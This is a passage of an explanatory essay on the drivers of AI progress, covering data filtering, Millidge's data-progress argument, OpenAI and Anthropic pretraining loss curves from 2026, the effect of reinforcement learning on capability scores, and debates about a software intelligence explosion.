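where the σ² values, from largest to smallest, say how much each kind adds to the error if the model doesn't learn it. Let junk have a value of 9 and two useful kinds have values of 4 and 1. A model with two slots spends one on the junk and has to give up the useful kind worth 1. A model with three slots learns everything, and the junk costs it nothing. False statements are different, because a model that keeps reading that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it. In a small check of Common Crawl, though, pages that supported the right answer to a test question outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least ten to one.

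These results depend on running out of new text. In the 670-million-token sample, DCLM-Baseline keeps 14 million tokens, so a run of 11 billion tokens goes through them almost 800 times, compared with about 16 times for the raw sample. Larger raw samples took more passes to overtake the filtered text, with a billion-weight model needing about one pass over 670 million tokens but about ten over 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the whole pool would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered dataset, at around 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest pretraining run, and they agree that filtering matters until then.

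So better filtering becomes less valuable as compute grows, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases, as Forethought also notes. The factor of 12 shouldn't be applied to a large run. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, filtering still helps even the largest runs. Developers who train a model far beyond 20 tokens per weight, to make it cheaper to use, will need the discarded text at a lower level of compute.

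### Millidge's argument

Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, had predicted the result a year earlier. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he argued that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever compute doesn't explain, and that a large part of it comes from better data. His main example is that Qwen3 performs far better than the older Llama 2, although the two open models have nearly the same architecture and training setup. Llama 2 trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3 also trained on huge amounts of synthetic (AI-written) mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

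He compares this to the Flynn effect, the rise in people's IQ scores over the twentieth century, and to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth and who does much better than an equally gifted child who has never seen an exam. He also cites the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which pay people to write and label training examples. Each took in around a billion dollars, most of it, as far as he could tell, from AI laboratories.

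Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence and that his case was "theoretically just vibes". He proposed testing it by training 2022 and 2025 recipes on 2022 and 2025 data with the same compute, and said he would bet heavily on the datasets. Patel and Han's experiment is close to that design, and its results support his prediction.

But it doesn't test his main explanation. Ultra-FineWeb is filtered web text, and Patel and Han say they did not investigate synthetic data. If Millidge is right about Qwen3, the gain from data in commercial models could be much larger than 12, and also more specific to the tests. In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Millidge thought it unlikely that AI would get extremely good at whatever people put into a benchmark and still disappoint elsewhere, because models already generalize beyond their training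 tasks to some extent.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho thinks synthetic data is the strongest part of Millidge's case, citing savings like DistilBERT's. He also notes that models kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. But he isn't convinced that synthetic data accounts for enough of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on it still found very fast progress.

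How long the gains can last also depends on synthetic data. Filtering can improve a fixed supply of text only to a point, and the web isn't growing fast enough to supply ever larger training runs. Patel and Han think pretraining progress would stall if synthetic text turned out to be a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect that. As a reason progress could continue, they cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that much of the past work on datasets was trial and error, which AI systems could do themselves.

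## The pretraining loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Patel and Han's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Companies that train far bigger models usually keep their results secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic replied with its own figures on 4 December. The two companies were debating a safety proposal for developers to promise not to push the loss below an agreed limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The figures also give outsiders a rare look at how fast pretraining has improved at the largest scale.

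### OpenAI's curve

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. Predicting text and compressing it are equivalent, because a program can store a token in fewer bits when the model gives it a higher probability. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to about 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.73 to about 1.05.

OpenAI measured the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on a fixed sample of held-out code from its own codebase. It tested the base models, which had been pretrained but not trained further. The table's rounded values for the two oldest models come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from a Chinese-language news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

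| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2022 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| o3, April 2025 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The analysis left out the unreleased model and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times.

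Progress before 2026 was also uneven. The loss dropped by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by only about 0.01 over the next two years, excluding the larger GPT-4.5. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

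### Why a speed-up is surprising

An ordinary scaling law predicts smaller and smaller drops in loss, the opposite of what METR found. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the removable loss that remains. With an exponent of 0.1, a removable loss of 0.40 falls to 0.32, then 0.25, then 0.20. A company that multiplied its compute by the same factor every year should therefore see its curve flatten.

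For the curve to steepen, effective compute has to grow much faster than before, through more FLOPs, better methods or better data. If the loss starts the year at *L* and falls by *d*, effective compute must grow by a factor of

(1 − d/(L − E))^(−1/α)

where *E* is the irreducible loss. With *L* at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the two slopes from METR's fit would require these growth rates:

| Assumed irreducible loss | To lower the loss by 0.022 a year | To lower it by 0.156 a year |
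|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 140 times |

The exponent here is only illustrative, and nobody knows the irreducible loss for OpenAI's code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself lists this unknown as a difficulty with his proposal. The curve therefore shows that something sped up a great deal, but it can't give a rate to compare with the earlier estimates of threefold or tenfold a year.

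### Tokenizers and code

Part of the bend could come from how the loss is measured. Suppose a model gives a line of code a total probability of 1/16. If the tokenizer splits the line into four tokens, the average loss per token is ln 16 divided by 4, or 0.69. If a newer tokenizer splits it into three, the average is 0.92, although the model predicts the line equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the published figures don't correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o may have improved on GPT-4 by more than the curve shows, and the flat years may have been less flat than they look. That would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

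The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Ord has also objected to measuring loss on code, because developers now train on more code than they used to, which lowers the loss on code even if the models have become no better at predicting other text.

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence on the second objection. The study measured the loss of the base versions of 19 open models on recent code, web text and miscellaneous documents. Models that did well on one kind of text generally did well on the others, and the study's main result hardly depended on which kind it used. This makes Ord's objection less worrying, although OpenAI may have changed its mix of training text more than the developers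 of those 19 models did.

### Two years of research at once

The bend in METR's line may have an ordinary explanation in OpenAI's recent history. In a forum comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) says it is common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI founder, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. Spud dates from about March 2026, which is when the line bends.

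On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and applied two years of ordinary improvements together, then trained larger and larger models with compute that had accumulated in the meantime. The timing is plausible, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three or four months, and gw counts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and faults METR for leaving it out.

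If OpenAI was catching up, the slope since February is a poor guide to its long-run pace. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2, roughly twice METR's figure for the years before 2026 and a quarter of its figure for the period since. A catch-up would also end once OpenAI ran out of stored ideas and spare compute. There is no sign of that yet, since the unreleased November model's loss is another 0.029 below GPT-6.2's.

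Larsen and colleagues expect a limit on loss to produce the same pattern. Researchers would keep finding improvements that the company wasn't allowed to use, and if it later dropped the limit, its models could quickly return to near the original trend. If gw is right, OpenAI has already gone through something like this by accident.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's figures help to test whether the speed-up was peculiar to OpenAI. They come from Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 advice on model size the Chinchilla study corrected, and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss curve since Claude 1, and 机器之心 reports the values:

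| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

These numbers look much lower than OpenAI's, but each company uses its own data and units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare only the shapes of the two curves.

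By 机器之心's own figures, the loss on Anthropic's curve fell by about 0.02 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.04 a year from there to the unreleased November model. That suggests a milder change than the sharp downward turn 机器之心 describes in 2026. Even the doubling is a little overstated, because it compares a model Anthropic has not released with older ones dated by their release.

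If AI research had sped up sevenfold everywhere, the speed-up should be visible in Anthropic's curve too. The two companies' curves differ, which supports the view that much of the bend in OpenAI's curve came from its own stalled pretraining. Both companies could still have shared a smaller speed-up.

### Frontier models under 10²⁶ FLOPs

According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each to train, and many took far less. Some of these were the most capable models available when they came out. Kaplan attributes this to algorithms, which he says have improved so fast in the past few years that they now account for most of the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOPs for a single run.

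This statement comes from someone who has seen the internal data, and it credits algorithms over scale more strongly than most of the published studies do. But an upper limit on recent models' compute doesn't show how compute changed from year to year. "Algorithms" here may also include better training data, as it does in much of the literature. Kaplan also says that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A count of one run's FLOPs can leave out much of that compute, just as the small figure for training DistilBERT left out the compute used to train BERT.

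Neither company has disclosed how much of its progress came from architecture, data or compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis instead of dates, which would show how much of the fall in loss came from bigger runs. Separating the effect of better training text from that of better training recipes would take something like Patel and Han's experiment, at a scale only a few companies can afford.

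### Reinforcement learning

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This stage taught reasoning models such as o1 and o3 to work through a problem at length before answering.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, partly for this reason. His comparison uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. These are the values 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models:

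| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern, with smaller differences in score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279 but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

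Epoch AI puts the gap between GPT-4o and o3 at about 18 points on its own version of the index. From September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, to the summer of 2026, the best score on that index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models that don't reason. The gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have practically the same pretraining loss, is therefore larger than the best score's rise in a year.

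Reinforcement learning doesn't account for all of this acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers started using more reinforcement learning, having models write out their reasoning, and spending more compute on each answer, all within a few months. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such restrictions.

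Better pretraining may also be what makes reinforcement learning work, because training can only reinforce a success if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, it has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem one time in 10,000, that chance falls to 0.16%, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Forethought cites studies in which small models trained with reinforcement learning levelled off far below larger ones, and suspects that the value of reinforcement learning depends strongly on scale. Nobody has measured this as cleanly as the gain from the transformer, partly because so many other stages of training come first.

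Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve without any change in pretraining loss. He studied 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion weights. He predicted each model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date, and the formula explained 90% of the variance in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast as their overall progress, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

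That suggests a roughly even split between pretraining and everything else, at least for open models. But the formula simply adds the two effects, which would be wrong if a better base model also gains more from reinforcement learning. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit on loss forced companies to put all their effort into later training. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

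Loss and capability also change at different rates. OpenAI's loss barely moved between 2023 and 2025, while its models' scores rose quickly. According to 机器之心, METR observed that when the loss began falling about seven times faster, the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

### If compute stops growing

Compute, data, pretraining methods and reinforcement learning advanced together in these years, so the curves can't show what would happen if one of them stopped advancing. The question matters most for compute, because some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. That could happen only if algorithms can keep improving without larger training runs.

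The MIT experiments suggest that past progress would have been slower under those conditions. Forethought uses the study's projections for 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, better algorithms increased efficiency 21,400-fold, doubling it about every 7 months. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the same inventions would have increased efficiency 155-fold, doubling it about every 13 months. Most of that smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the transformer.

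But this may be a poor guide to the future, because more compute may also help researchers find new designs. A new idea usually has to beat a baseline that people have spent years tuning, which is easier in a large experiment if the idea's advantage grows with scale. Forethought gives the example of a world where nobody had discovered the transformer. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built transformer would be so much better than an LSTM that researchers could hardly miss it. Similarly, a company with 10³² FLOPs might find many improvements that nobody can detect at 10²⁷. If its compute then stopped growing, it could still have many new ideas to explore, and progress might be faster than one would expect from history.

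I find the first part of this argument more secure, because the slowdown at fixed compute follows from measured curves, though they have to be extrapolated a long way. Nobody knows how many undiscovered designs there are at 10³² FLOPs.

Tom Davidson, also writing for Forethought, argues that the correction for fixed compute is probably small anyway. Many models of an intelligence explosion depend on a number *r*:

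r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input

If *r* is above 1, each round of improvements speeds up the next, and if it is below 1, progress fizzles out. Scale-dependent gains inflate the numerator of *r* when people measure them while compute is growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the new model, so the company records a gain of 3.3. To find the gain at fixed compute, it should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOPs. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

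This correction is much smaller than Forethought's because the comparison covers only one year. This year's recipe and last year's both use the transformer, so its growing advantage over the LSTM cancels out.

Davidson's correction is large enough to matter, however. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln 2.5 is 24% smaller than ln 3.3. An *r* of 1.5 would drop to about 1.1 and stay above the threshold, but an *r* of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9 and fall below it. Davidson is also guessing how companies calculate their gains. He asks them to publish the data needed for the fixed-compute comparison, which would be more informative than either loss curve.

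### An avalanche in 2027?

Pachocki expects AI systems themselves to start making advances in pretraining. In a post quoted by overfeed.news, he says a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that "a similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably follow as soon as 2027. He also expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027 at the pace METR fitted for 2026, and in spring 2028 at the earlier pace.

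There is already some evidence that AI is speeding up this research. In the small-scale contests described earlier, agents improved training recipes and set records, mostly by tuning and combining known methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said in a personal capacity that much of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently rather than from having more of it. The companies are also preparing for AI to speed up research further. 机器之心 reports that Dario Amodei has proposed waiting some days before letting a newly trained internal model work on AI research, and that Kaplan wants developers to track how much AI accelerates that work.

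In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) names the share of model development done by AI as one of two things to watch in 2027. That share will be hard to judge from loss alone, because a burst of AI-made inventions and another round of larger training runs would change the loss curve in the same way.

The comparison with mathematics also has a weakness. A computer can check a finished proof for little money, whereas the only way to check a new training method is to train models with it. If the method's advantage grows with scale, those models may have to be large. AI systems could still help by predicting from small experiments which methods will work in large ones, something human researchers have often failed to do.
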